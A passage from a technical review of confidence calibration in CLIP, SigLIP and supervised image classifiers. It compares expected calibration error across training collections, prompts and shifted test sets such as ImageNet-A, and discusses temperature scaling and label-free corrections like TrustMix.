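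Levine and colleagues found little sign that the number of classes matters. On datasets with 10, 100, 397 and 1,000 classes, the temperature that gave the lowest ECE was nearly the same for any one model, about 1.55 for one and 1.35 for another. Both values are above 1, which means the learned scale made the models overconfident. A temperature of 1.55 reduces a scale of 100 to about 65, which would lower the candle's probability in the two-class example from 88% to 78%. The similar temperatures across datasets suggest that any mismatch comes more from the switch from captions to class names than from the number of names, though none of the four datasets is a hard test set.

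The mismatch can also be small. Yoon and colleagues measured an ECE of only 2.1% for two of OpenAI's models on ordinary ImageNet images, using 1,000 class names and the original scale.

### The training collection

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) contains the largest comparison of CLIP with supervised models. It covers 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 ImageNet models trained without captions. Some of the 127 were trained on ImageNet alone, some were pretrained on a much larger dataset, and eight were pretrained contrastively on images without text. The architectures include ResNets, ConvNeXts, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers.

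Each zero-shot model was trained on either WIT, the 400 million image-text pairs that OpenAI gathered for the original CLIP, or a version of LAION with 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs. The test sets include ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, but the calibration plots cover only ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

CLIP models weren't consistently better calibrated than the others. When Tu and colleagues plotted ECE against accuracy, the models trained on WIT and LAION formed separate clusters. Even within LAION, models of similar accuracy could differ in calibration if they were trained on subsets of different sizes. The models trained on LAION-80M were much worse calibrated than the standard ImageNet models. This supports Vishniakov and colleagues' suggestion that Google's more favourable results applied to OpenAI's models in particular.

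The comparison uses public models, which may differ in training recipe as well as data. It also plots the results on a graph, so the groups are clearer than the exact gaps between them. In the extended version of the study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) give more figures, raise the number of zero-shot models to 84 and add several newer training collections. CommonPool, like LAION, comes from the web archive Common Crawl. MetaCLIP and DFN contain more carefully selected image-text pairs. The table shows averages, in per cent, over several test sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The larger network was trained on a larger version of CommonPool.

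| Training collection | ViT-B/16, accuracy | ViT-B/16, ECE | ViT-L/14, accuracy | ViT-L/14, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 61 | 13 | 68 | 17 |
| LAION-2B | 64 | 13 | 72 | 11 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 67 | 9 | 76 | 9 |
| DFN-2B | 70 | 12 | 78 | 7 |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 43 | 6 | 72 | 3 |
| CommonPool, filtered by a CLIP model | 53 | 11 | 75 | 8 |

Two of the ViT-L/14 models have 72% accuracy, but one has an ECE of 11% and the other 3%. Neither accuracy nor architecture can explain that difference. A ConvNeXt trained on LAION-2B had 64% accuracy and an ECE of 12%, almost the same as the ViT-B/16 trained on the same data.

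Filtering CommonPool with an existing CLIP model raised accuracy for both networks but also raised ECE by five points, possibly because the filter keeps pairs that are easy to match, so training settles on a scale that is too high for harder pictures. The experiments don't test this explanation, and careful selection doesn't always hurt calibration, since the MetaCLIP models were better calibrated than those trained on LAION-400M. Tu and colleagues conclude that better selection of training pairs has only a limited effect on calibration.

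More training data seems to improve calibration within a single collection. Levine and colleagues compared LAION-400M and LAION-2B versions of three transformers, averaging the ECE over three ordinary datasets. The LAION-2B version had the lower ECE each time, for example 3.2% instead of 6.7% for ViT-L/14. Two ResNet-50 models trained on only 12 and 15 million pairs had an ECE of about 27%. The design of the image network probably doesn't explain this high error, because OpenAI's ResNet-50 averaged 5.6% over eleven datasets in the tests by Yoon and colleagues. But size can't be the only factor, since the table shows large differences between collections of similar size.

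A third study, *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), went beyond CLIP and tested 35 image-text models, including SigLIP and BLIP, which also learns to write captions. Before temperature scaling, the image-text models weren't necessarily better calibrated than the ImageNet models on ordinary ImageNet, ImageNet-R and sketches, and some ImageNet models had a lower ECE. Temperature scaling changed the comparison in favour of the image-text models.

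### Models trained with a sigmoid loss

For each pair in SigLIP's training, Zhai and colleagues estimate the probability that the image and the text belong together as

1 / (1 + exp(−(s × cos(v, t) + b)))

The bias b is also a learned number. Training starts with s = 10 and b = −10 because almost all the pairs in a batch are mismatched. A pair with a similarity of zero then has a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, close to the true share of matching pairs in a batch of 32,000.

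People rarely use these match probabilities to classify images. They usually put SigLIP's scores for all the classes through a softmax, as with CLIP (*BiCLIP*, 2026). The bias adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels. Suppose one picture has scores of 4 and 2 for two classes, and another has −2 and −4. The sigmoid gives the first picture match probabilities of 98% and 88%, and the second 12% and 2%, but the softmax gives both pictures a confidence of 88%. The softmax discards SigLIP's information about whether any class on the list fits, and SigLIP's training loss isn't computed from the softmax probabilities.

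This doesn't mean the softmax probabilities must be wrong. If a SigLIP model fitted its training data perfectly, its score for image x and text y would be

log[p(y|x) / p(y)] − log(n − 1)

where p(y|x) is the probability of the text given the image, p(y) is how common the text is overall, and n is the number of pairs in a batch. The last term cancels in the softmax, just as the bias does. The resulting probabilities are proportional to p(y|x)/p(y), which is correct for a test set in which all the classes are equally common. A perfect fit to CLIP's loss leads to the same probabilities. Any difference in calibration must therefore come from imperfect fitting or from other differences between the models.

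The available measurements disagree somewhat. *Language as a Label* (2025) tested several image-text models on a small set of photographs of everyday postures, such as sitting and standing. With one temperature shared by all models, OpenCLIP and the newer MetaCLIP 2 were better calibrated than SigLIP. According to the paper, SigLIP's scores are flatter because a sigmoid loss doesn't make the classes compete. But the shared temperature may suit the CLIP models better because their similarities are more spread out, and the paper says that SigLIP may need its own scaling.

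When each model uses its own scale, SigLIP and OpenAI's models differ little in calibration. Tu and colleagues report an average ECE of 8% for SigLIP with a ViT-B/16 and 7% with a ViT-L/16, compared with 6% for OpenAI's models of similar size. SigLIP was more accurate, by nine points with the smaller network and three with the larger. They rate SigLIP as weak on calibration in their summary table but describe its calibration error as low in the text. A gap of one or two points does not strongly support either description, and the two families were trained on different images.

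The large version of ViTamin, another image-text model in the same comparison, had the highest accuracy of any model, at 79%, but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 21%. The base version had an accuracy of 62% and an ECE of 37%. For both versions, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if the models gave nearly every answer with full confidence. Strong underconfidence could produce the same ECE, though, so the averages don't prove that they did.

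### How much the prompt matters

A zero-shot model's class vectors depend on how the user phrases the class names, whereas a supervised classifier's class weights are fixed. OpenAI's standard method combines 80 templates, such as "a photo of a {class}" or "a drawing of a {class}". Tu and colleagues tried smaller sets on five of OpenAI's models. Using a single template instead of all 80 lowered both accuracy and calibration error.

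The improvement is small. In the extended study, using one template instead of 80 left the average ECE unchanged to the nearest percentage point for both the ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, though accuracy dropped by two points. Tu and colleagues also tried prompts written by language models. Most of these matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of the 80 templates, but none clearly improved calibration, and one set raised the ECE by about two points.

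Individual templates can differ more. Yoon and colleagues ran 80 of them one at a time on a dataset of car models and found clearly different ECEs among templates with similar accuracy. They traced the differences to how widely a template spreads out the class vectors. Their measure is the average distance from the centre:

dispersion = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖t̄ − tᵢ‖

Here N is the number of classes, tᵢ is the vector of class i and t̄ is the average of all the class vectors. Among templates with close to the best accuracy, those with more dispersion tended to have a lower ECE. The correlation averaged −0.70 for the ResNet-50 and −0.76 for ViT-B/16 across several datasets. Short templates such as "a" and "this is a photo of" spread the vectors widely, while "the nearest shape in this image is" bunched them together.

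The spacing of CLIP's text vectors partly explains its calibration. An image's similarity to one class's text vector can exceed its similarity to another's by at most the distance between the two vectors. If they are 0.02 apart, then at a logit scale of 100, two-class confidence can't exceed 88% for any image. Closely spaced vectors therefore tend to lower confidence. This worsens calibration where CLIP is already underconfident, as Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* for Caltech101, a set of everyday object photographs. It could improve calibration where CLIP is overconfident.

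An experiment with four templates fits this reading, at least for the ResNet-50. Yoon and colleagues averaged the logits from "a photo of a", "a photo of the", "a picture of a" and "a picture of the". The ResNet-50's ECE fell from 21.3% to 17.0% on ImageNet-A but rose from 2.1% to 5.6% on ImageNet-R and from 2.1% to 5.2% on ordinary ImageNet. We would expect this pattern if averaging lowered confidence on all three datasets. ViT-B/16's ECE changed by less than one percentage point on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. A template chosen for its calibration on ordinary photographs may not be the best one for hard images.

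### Renditions and filtered photographs

The largest difference is not visible in the averages over test sets. The table shows Yoon and colleagues' results, in per cent, for two of OpenAI's models with the single template "a photo of a". ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Test set | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, ECE | ViT-B/16, accuracy | ViT-B/16, ECE |
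|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.1 | 2.1 | 66.7 | 2.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 51.4 | 3.3 | 60.8 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33.3 | 3.2 | 46.1 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 56.0 | 2.1 | 74.0 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 21.7 | 21.3 | 47.8 | 8.6 |

Other teams have closely reproduced the ViT-B/16 figures. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) reports an ECE of 8.4% on ImageNet-A and 3.5% on ImageNet-R, and Jiang and colleagues measured 8.3% and 3.5% in 2026. All three papers test the same 2021 model, so their results don't show how well calibrated newer models are.

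CLIP's ViT-B/16 is well calibrated compared with the supervised networks that Pinto and colleagues measured, but it is not the best. ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B with ImageNet-21K pretraining had about the same ECE as CLIP on ImageNet-A and slightly lower ECE on ImageNet-R. When trained on ImageNet alone, the same two networks had more than twice CLIP's ECE on both sets. The figures come from different papers with different image preparation, so a gap of about a point means little.

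Training on different data can remove this advantage. Vishniakov and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M. Its ECE on ImageNet-R was 13.3%, almost four times that of OpenAI's version, though the two are nearly equal in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

The ResNet-50's calibration error on ImageNet-A must include a good deal of overconfidence, because its accuracy is too low for underconfidence to produce such a large gap. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence there was about 43%, twice its accuracy. On the sketches, its average confidence was within about three points of its accuracy, which was only 33%, so low accuracy doesn't in itself make CLIP badly calibrated. The model's confidence fell along with its accuracy on the sketches, but fell much less than its accuracy on ImageNet-A.

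ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R both have 200 classes, so the number of classes can't explain the difference between them. A more likely cause is the ResNet-50 filter used to build ImageNet-A, which can make another model look overconfident if it tends to make the same mistakes as ResNet-50. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 100 photographs a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right. A filter based on a different network might remove 70 of those 80 but only 5 of the 20 mistakes. The model gets 10 of the remaining 25 photographs right, so its accuracy falls to 40% while its confidence stays at 0.8.

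CLIP's ResNet-50 has nearly the same architecture as the networks used to filter the images, which may be why its results degrade more than ViT-B/16's. But ViT-B/16 is also more accurate, so the effects of architectural similarity and accuracy are hard to separate.

Training data probably matters as well. CLIP was trained on many renditions from the web, often with captions that name what they depict. The photographs in ImageNet-A are ordinary in style, but many contain misleading cues, and training on such captions doesn't necessarily make a model rely on those cues less.

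Wrong labels may account for some of the gap in ECE. Volkov and colleagues estimate that they are about four percentage points more common in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet-R, so they could explain up to about four points of the gap. That is a small part of the 19-point gap for ResNet-50 but could be most of the five-point gap for ViT-B/16.

ObjectNet was not filtered the way ImageNet-A was, and its images don't resemble pictures on the web as ImageNet-R's do, so CLIP's results on those two sets are a poor guide to its calibration on ObjectNet. The figures from Tu and colleagues include ObjectNet only in an average, which could hide a large error there.

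## Does correcting confidence on ordinary images help on the hard ones?

The effect on hard images depends mainly on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident on ordinary ones. Many CLIP models are overconfident, so temperature scaling lowers their confidence, which usually improves calibration on harder images too. Some recent supervised models are underconfident, so temperature scaling raises their confidence. This can leave them overconfident on harder images and worse calibrated there than before. Two research teams reported these opposite outcomes on ImageNet-A in 2024 and 2025.

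### Why one temperature doesn't suit every test set

Temperature scaling uses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out images. Write z for the original logits, y for the true class and pₖ for the probabilities after scaling. Setting the derivative of the average negative log-likelihood with respect to 1/T to zero gives

average of z_y = average of Σₖ pₖ zₖ

The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is what that average would be if the true classes occurred as often as the model's probabilities imply. On a harder test set, the true class more often has a lower logit than the predicted class. The two sides then match only if the probabilities are flatter, which requires a higher temperature unless the model's logits have already moved closer together.

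A single temperature works on both ordinary and hard images only if the model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy on the hard ones. Suppose a model has two classes, its logits always differ by 2, and its accuracy on ordinary images is 88%. At temperature T = 1, its confidence is also 88%. On a harder set where its accuracy is 70%, the best temperature is about 2.4, and keeping T = 1 leaves the model overconfident by 18 points. If the logits differed by only 0.85 on the harder images, T = 1 would suit both sets.

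The Google paper *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* calculated the best temperature for each model at every severity level of ImageNet-C. Most models were slightly overconfident on clean images and became more overconfident as the corruption got worse. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2021) noted that work on correcting the confidence of trained networks had so far concentrated on images like the training images.

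*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) trained ResNet-50s to recognise broad classes from some of their subtypes and tested them on the others. A network might learn "dog" from certain breeds, for example, and be tested on different ones. Fitting a temperature on held-out images of the familiar subtypes lowered the ECE on unfamiliar subtypes by 18% to 57%, depending on the dataset, but left a large gap between the two. On one dataset, the ECE on unfamiliar subtypes fell from 21.7% to 17.8%, compared with 1.4% on familiar ones.

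Vector scaling, a more flexible correction that adjusts each class's logit separately, did not transfer better. It gave the lowest ECE on familiar subtypes, but on another dataset its ECE on unfamiliar ones was 25.3%, compared with 19.6% for a single temperature. The researchers suspected that it had overfitted the familiar subtypes. Four more architectures also still had a gap between familiar and unfamiliar subtypes on every dataset. But the single temperature always helped, because these networks were overconfident and it lowered their confidence.

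### Recent models that are underconfident on ordinary images

Hekler and colleagues found models for which temperature scaling had the opposite effect. They compared three older models from the timm library with three newer ones from the same library, which they called "current-generation".

| Model | Group | Training before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | older | none |
| Swin-S3-B | older | none |
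| ViT-B/16 | older | ImageNet-21K with labels |
| ConvNeXt-B | newer | ImageNet-21K |
| BEiT-B/16 | newer | ImageNet-21K, filling in hidden parts of images, then with labels |
| EVA-S/14 | newer | ImageNet-21K, filling in hidden parts of images |

The team fitted each correction on a random 10% of the ImageNet validation images and tested it on the other 90%. They then applied the same corrections, without refitting, to ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and 95 versions of ImageNet-C (19 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity). They did not test on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet, or include any CLIP model.

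On ordinary images, the newer models were more accurate but had a higher ECE. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, while ViT had 81.8% and 3.8%. The reliability diagrams showed that the newer models were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%. The pattern also held with 25 or 50 bins instead of 15.

Distribution shift affected the two groups differently. On ImageNetV2, the newer models' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on ordinary images, while the older models' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher. On ImageNet-C, the older models' ECE rose with the severity of the damage, while the newer models' ECE fell. On ImageNet-A, the older models became extremely overconfident, but the newer models' ECE stayed about the same. ConvNeXt's ECE was slightly lower than on ordinary images, and the model remained underconfident.

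On ordinary images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6% and ViT's from 3.8% to 2.1%. On the shifted photographs, the results varied by model.

| Model | Effect of scaling on ECE, ImageNetV2 | Effect of scaling on ECE, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | lower | lower, but by less |
| ViT-B/16 | lower | lower, but by less |
| Swin-S3-B | almost none | almost none |
| ConvNeXt-B | much lower | higher |
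| EVA-S/14 | higher | higher |

Hekler's team report the ImageNet-A results in words and graphs, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size. They give exact figures for EVA on ImageNet-C, where temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at severity level 4 and 3.4 points at level 5.

The team also tried three more flexible corrections. Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. Isotonic regression and splines gave the lowest ECE on ordinary images, but their advantage shrank as the shift grew. For ViT on the most severely damaged images, both forms of temperature scaling did better than isotonic regression and splines. For EVA at the two highest severity levels, every correction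 made calibration worse.

### When two errors cancel

The newer models' ECE may be stable because their confidence closely tracks the difficulty of the images. Errors could also be cancelling out. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Google, 2021) describes this effect, in which distribution shift offsets a model's underconfidence.

The Google team gave the example of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of convolutional networks trained partly on labels that an earlier network had assigned to unlabelled images. These networks were strongly underconfident on ordinary images, and their ECE could fall as the corruptions in ImageNet-C grew more severe. After temperature scaling on ordinary images, their ECE rose with the severity of the corruptions, as it did for every other family.

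NoisyStudent was also the only family in the study trained with label smoothing. This may explain its underconfidence, because smoothing lowered confidence in the team's EfficientNet-B4 experiments. The team recommended training without label smoothing and fitting a temperature afterwards.

The table below shows the cancellation with invented percentages. It assumes that scaling changes average confidence by the same number of points on every test set. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy.

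| Model and images | Accuracy | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident model, ordinary | 86 | 78 | −8 | 86 | 0 |
| Underconfident model, slightly harder | 76 | 72 | −4 | 80 | +4 |
| Underconfident model, very hard | 58 | 64 | +6 | 72 | +14 |
| Overconfident model, ordinary | 80 | 86 | +6 | 80 | 0 |
| Overconfident model, very hard | 40 | 64 | +24 | 58 | +18 |

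Before scaling, the underconfident model's confidence is 8 points below its accuracy on ordinary images and 6 points above it on very hard ones. The two errors are similar in size but opposite in direction, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shifts by 14 points. Scaling removes the underconfidence on ordinary images, but increases the error on the very hard ones to 14 points. For the overconfident model, scaling reduces the error on both sets.

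If b is the gap on ordinary images and d is the amount by which a shift raises it, the error on the shifted images is |b + d| before scaling and |d| afterwards. When d is positive, scaling always helps an overconfident model, but it helps an underconfident one only if d is less than half the size of b. In the table, the slightly harder images are exactly at this limit, with an error of 4 points before and after scaling.

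### Cancellation or real robustness?

The 2025 data mostly support cancellation as the reason for the stable ECE. Hekler and colleagues explain the falling ECE on shifted images this way, and their results after temperature scaling also point to cancellation. When the newer models' confidence was corrected on ordinary images, their ECE rose sharply under severe shift. It would have stayed low everywhere if their confidence had closely followed the difficulty of the images.

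*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) reports the same pattern for a ViT-B/16 tested on ordinary ImageNet and on the most severe level of ImageNet-C. Temperature scaling lowered the model's ECE from 5.8% to 3.4% on ordinary images but raised it from 2.8% to 10.1% on damaged ones. Someone who saw only the uncorrected figures might think the model was better calibrated on badly damaged photographs than on clean ones.

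The newer models still seem to have some real advantage on hard images beyond the effect of starting out underconfident. In Hekler's study, they had a lower ECE than the older models under severe shift even after correction, and their confidence moved less towards overconfidence.

It is hard to tell where this advantage comes from. All three newer models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but only one of the older models was, so the difference between generations partly reflects the amount of data. The comparison also favours the newer models because they are more accurate and because ImageNet-A was filtered to keep images that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

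Scaling increased ConvNeXt's calibration error on ImageNet-A, which doesn't fit the simple rule. Before scaling, ConvNeXt was still underconfident there, with an ECE slightly below 9.4%, so the shift had apparently changed the gap between its confidence and accuracy very little. Raising its confidence by about 9 points should therefore have nearly removed the error. Scaling must have changed its confidence much more on ImageNet-A than on ordinary images.

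One possible reason is that the same temperature has a larger effect on less certain predictions. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2/3 is the same as raising every probability to the power of 1.5 and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90 and divides the other 0.10 equally among 100 classes. Its confidence rises to 0.996, a gain of about 10 points. If it gives the predicted class 0.50 and divides the rest equally among the same 100 classes, its confidence rises to 0.91, a gain of 41 points.

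ImageNet-A probably contains many more uncertain predictions than the ordinary validation set, so a temperature below 1 could easily replace underconfidence with a larger overconfidence there. Label smoothing might add to the effect, because it trains a network to spread some probability evenly over all the other classes. Hekler's team did not test this. They list architecture, pretraining data, altering images during training and regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting) as possible causes of the underconfidence, but say that separating them would require many large training runs.

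The underconfidence doesn't seem to come from ConvNeXt's design. The supervised ConvNeXt-B that Vishniakov and colleagues tested was almost as accurate on ordinary images, but its ECE there was only 2.5%. The two teams may have used different trained versions of the network or prepared the images differently. Results for ViT-B/16 also differed, with temperature scaling helping on shifted images in Hekler's tests but hurting in those by Ziomek's team. The effect of temperature scaling on one trained network is therefore weak evidence of its effect on another with the same architecture.

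Hekler and colleagues found further evidence that training matters when they fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four sets of medical images, from 780 breast ultrasounds to more than 100,000 retinal scans. The two convolutional designs, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were consistently more accurate and better calibrated. On artificially altered skin images, ECE rose along with classification error for all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the stability on ImageNet came from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, rather than from architecture. Temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable corrections on the medical images, though isotonic regression and splines had done better on ImageNet.

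Hekler's team recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for users who need reliable confidence. In their results, however, scaling gives ConvNeXt its low ECE on ordinary images but raises its ECE on ImageNet-A. To get the lower ECE on both kinds of image from the same model, a user would need another method to tell them apart and apply scaling only to the ordinary ones.

### Why CLIP models improved on ImageNet-A

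Tu and colleagues got a more encouraging result for CLIP. They fit a temperature for each model on half of the ImageNet validation set and kept the other half for testing. On ImageNet-A, scaling lowered the calibration error of the zero-shot CLIP models but did not clearly improve that of the 127 ImageNet models in the comparison.

After scaling, CLIP models were consistently better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, which they had not been before. This held on both ordinary and shifted images, whether measured by ECE or negative log-likelihood. Tu and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the extended version of their study, and suggest that CLIP models are relatively easy to calibrate across different kinds of image.

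This result doesn't contradict Hekler's if the CLIP models were already overconfident on ordinary images. Many probably were, since Levine and colleagues and Vishniakov and colleagues both found overconfidence in CLIP models trained on LAION. Temperature scaling would lower an overconfident model's confidence, which also needs to be lower on harder images.

Vishniakov's CLIP version of ConvNeXt-B was overconfident on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R, with ECEs of 8.5% and 14.1%. As a rough estimate, if scaling lowered its average confidence by 8 points on each set, its ECE on ImageNet-R would drop to about 6%, still well above the 2.8% that the supervised ConvNeXt-B reached without any correction.

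The direction of the original error may also explain why the other models in Tu's study showed no clear trend. Some were probably overconfident on ordinary images and others underconfident, so scaling would have helped some and hurt others. Hekler's results were mixed in this way, with ResNet-50 and ViT improving and ConvNeXt and EVA getting worse.

If this explanation is right, the benefit should be small for OpenAI's original CLIP models. In the tests by Yoon's team, the ResNet-50 version had an ECE of only about 2% on ordinary ImageNet, and a correction of that size could hardly remove its 21% error on ImageNet-A. Most of the improvement should therefore come from models trained on LAION, many of which are clearly overconfident. Tu and colleagues describe the improvement for CLIP models as a group, so we can't use their account to check this prediction.

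The difference may also arise because supervised classifiers were trained on ImageNet labels and zero-shot CLIP models were not. Ordinary ImageNet photographs therefore resemble a supervised model's training data but are just another test set for CLIP. If CLIP's accuracy and confidence change by more similar amounts between these photographs and ImageNet-A, a temperature fitted on the photographs should transfer better. It would not transfer perfectly, because even OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is clearly worse calibrated on ImageNet-A than on ordinary images.

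Comparing overconfident supervised models with equally overconfident CLIP models would help separate these explanations. If scaling helped both groups equally on ImageNet-A, the direction of the original error would be enough to explain the results. Neither Tu's nor Hekler's team made that comparison.

### One temperature for every task

Levine and colleagues tested whether a user could fit CLIP's temperature once and reuse it for other tasks, a method they call zero-shot-enabled temperature scaling. For each trained model, they fitted a temperature on ImageNet with the prompt "a photo of" followed by the class name. They then applied it to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny images, and SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. For comparison, they also fitted a separate temperature on each of these datasets, using its labels. The table gives the ECE in per cent, averaged over the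 three datasets and several prompts.

| Image network | Training pairs | No correction | Temperature from ImageNet | Temperature from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 4.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 6.3 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
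| ResNet-50 | 12 million pairs | 26.6 | 6.2 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 million pairs | 26.7 | 7.6 | 2.6 |

The ImageNet temperature lowered the average ECE of every model, including those not shown. The models with the highest initial error improved most. It removed more than 70% of the error for the two ResNet-50s, but only about a quarter for the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. We would expect this if each model has a bias that affects all datasets, plus a smaller error that varies by dataset.

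These results support reusing a temperature when the list of classes changes, but they are weaker evidence about hard images. CIFAR and SUN397 differ from ImageNet in subject and image size, but nobody selected their images because classifiers had failed on them. On ImageNet-A, the dataset-specific error could be much larger than the general bias, as it seems to be for OpenAI's ResNet-50.

### Adjusting to the test images

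Labels for the hard images would solve much of the problem, but users often have only the images. From these they can measure how confident a model is, but not how often it is right. A method that corrects confidence without labels therefore needs another source of information about accuracy, such as a second model or an assumption about unfamiliar images.

Li and colleagues' method, FRAP, uses a second model to estimate a supervised classifier's accuracy on unlabelled images. The second model is an image-text model, either CLIP or SigLIP. To make the two models' probabilities comparable, FRAP adjusts the image-text model's temperature to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a measure of difference that is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

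This usually improved calibration compared with CLIP's and SigLIP's raw similarities. On ImageNet, SigLIP's ECE fell from 42.7% to 17.1%. But people rarely use raw similarities without scaling them. In several cases, a fixed temperature of 0.01, equivalent to CLIP's usual scale of 100, gave a lower ECE than the adjusted temperature. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the adjustment raised CLIP's ECE from 2.7% to 7.3%.

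The supervised classifier may also be an unreliable guide on the hardest images. Li's team acknowledge that such classifiers tend to become overconfident under distribution shift, and an image-text model adjusted to match one could become overconfident too. This risk would be greatest on ImageNet-A with a ResNet-50 as the guide. The ImageNet tests covered ImageNetV2 and the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C, so they didn't measure how large the effect would be there.

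Ziomek and colleagues instead make a model less confident about images that look unfamiliar to it. Their method, TrustMix, measures how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those of the training images, allowing for the normal spread of the features. A small second network turns this distance into a trust weight w between 0 and 1. The general form of the method is

p = w × (model's distribution) + (1 − w) × (fallback distribution)

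The weight never rises as the distance grows. For classification, TrustMix mixes the model's logits with a fallback that reflects the average and spread of the model's logits on training images. Predictions for very unfamiliar images therefore depend little on the model's answer.

TrustMix can be fitted without shifted images. Some ordinary held-out images are more unusual than others, and TrustMix uses this variation to learn how quickly accuracy falls with distance. When Ziomek's team removed the most unusual held-out images, performance on shifted data typically dropped much more than when they removed the same number at random.

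On the ViT-B/16 described above, TrustMix lowered the ECE on ordinary images from 5.8% to 1.8%. On severely damaged images, the ECE was 2.1% with TrustMix and 2.8% without any correction, a difference within the margin of error. Temperature scaling raised the ECE on those images to 10.1%. Density-aware calibration, an earlier method that raises the temperature for images whose features are rare in the training data, gave 3.7% on ordinary images and 7.4% on damaged ones.

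The negative log-likelihood, a broader measure of the probabilities, barely changed despite the large differences in ECE. On the damaged images, it was 3.25 without correction, 3.27 with temperature scaling and 3.28 with TrustMix. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, a temperature fitted on clean images was raising the ECE by the fourth level of cloud cover but still lowered the negative log-likelihood at the fifth.

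All of TrustMix's tests on ImageNet and CIFAR used synthetic corruptions. Blur and noise may change a network's features in ways that are easy to detect. A cartoon in ImageNet-R may also look unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs. But many pictures in ImageNet-A are clear photographs of ordinary things, and the network may place them close to its training images and still misclassify them. A distance-based method could then leave the network's most confident mistakes unchanged.

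*Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tests calibration under natural shifts, using digits from three sources, the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of PACS, and ImageNet-Sketch. It compares its method with temperature scaling and with methods designed for shift, including TransCal, which uses importance weighting to count held-out images more heavily if they resemble the test images, and PseudoCal, which creates artificial examples by blending data. ImageNet-Sketch is the closest of these test sets to ImageNet-R, but its black-and-white drawings cover only one kind of rendition.

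Another approach is to train a network for good calibration under shifts not specified in advance. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) includes a check that such training does no harm on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 trained this way had an ECE of 0.65%, compared with 4.16% for standard training, or 1.14% after temperature scaling. Hekler's results for ConvNeXt after scaling show that low calibration error on ordinary images doesn't guarantee low calibration error on ImageNet-A.

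Across eight image tasks with natural shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues found that recent methods designed for shift were not necessarily better than simpler corrections. Methods that improved calibration on shifted images often worsened it on ordinary ones. Averaging the predictions of several models was among the most effective approaches, especially when the models had started from large pretrained networks. Under shift, correcting each model's confidence before averaging worked better than correcting the average.

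No ObjectNet results are available for these newer methods, and Tu's graphs of temperature scaling leave it out too. The safest option for a user who expects hard images is to label a sample of them. With 400 labelled images, an accuracy of about 60% has a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect overconfidence of 14 points, as in the invented example, and to check whether a temperature fitted on ordinary images has made the overconfidence worse.

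## What does adapting a pretrained model do to its confidence?

Adapting CLIP to a task usually makes it more confident, and on hard images its confidence tends to rise more than its accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet more than tripled one CLIP model's ECE on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Some methods remove much of the added calibration error, but the resulting models are often no better calibrated than the zero-shot model they started from. Most of the measurements come from OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models.

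### How adaptation spreads out the logits

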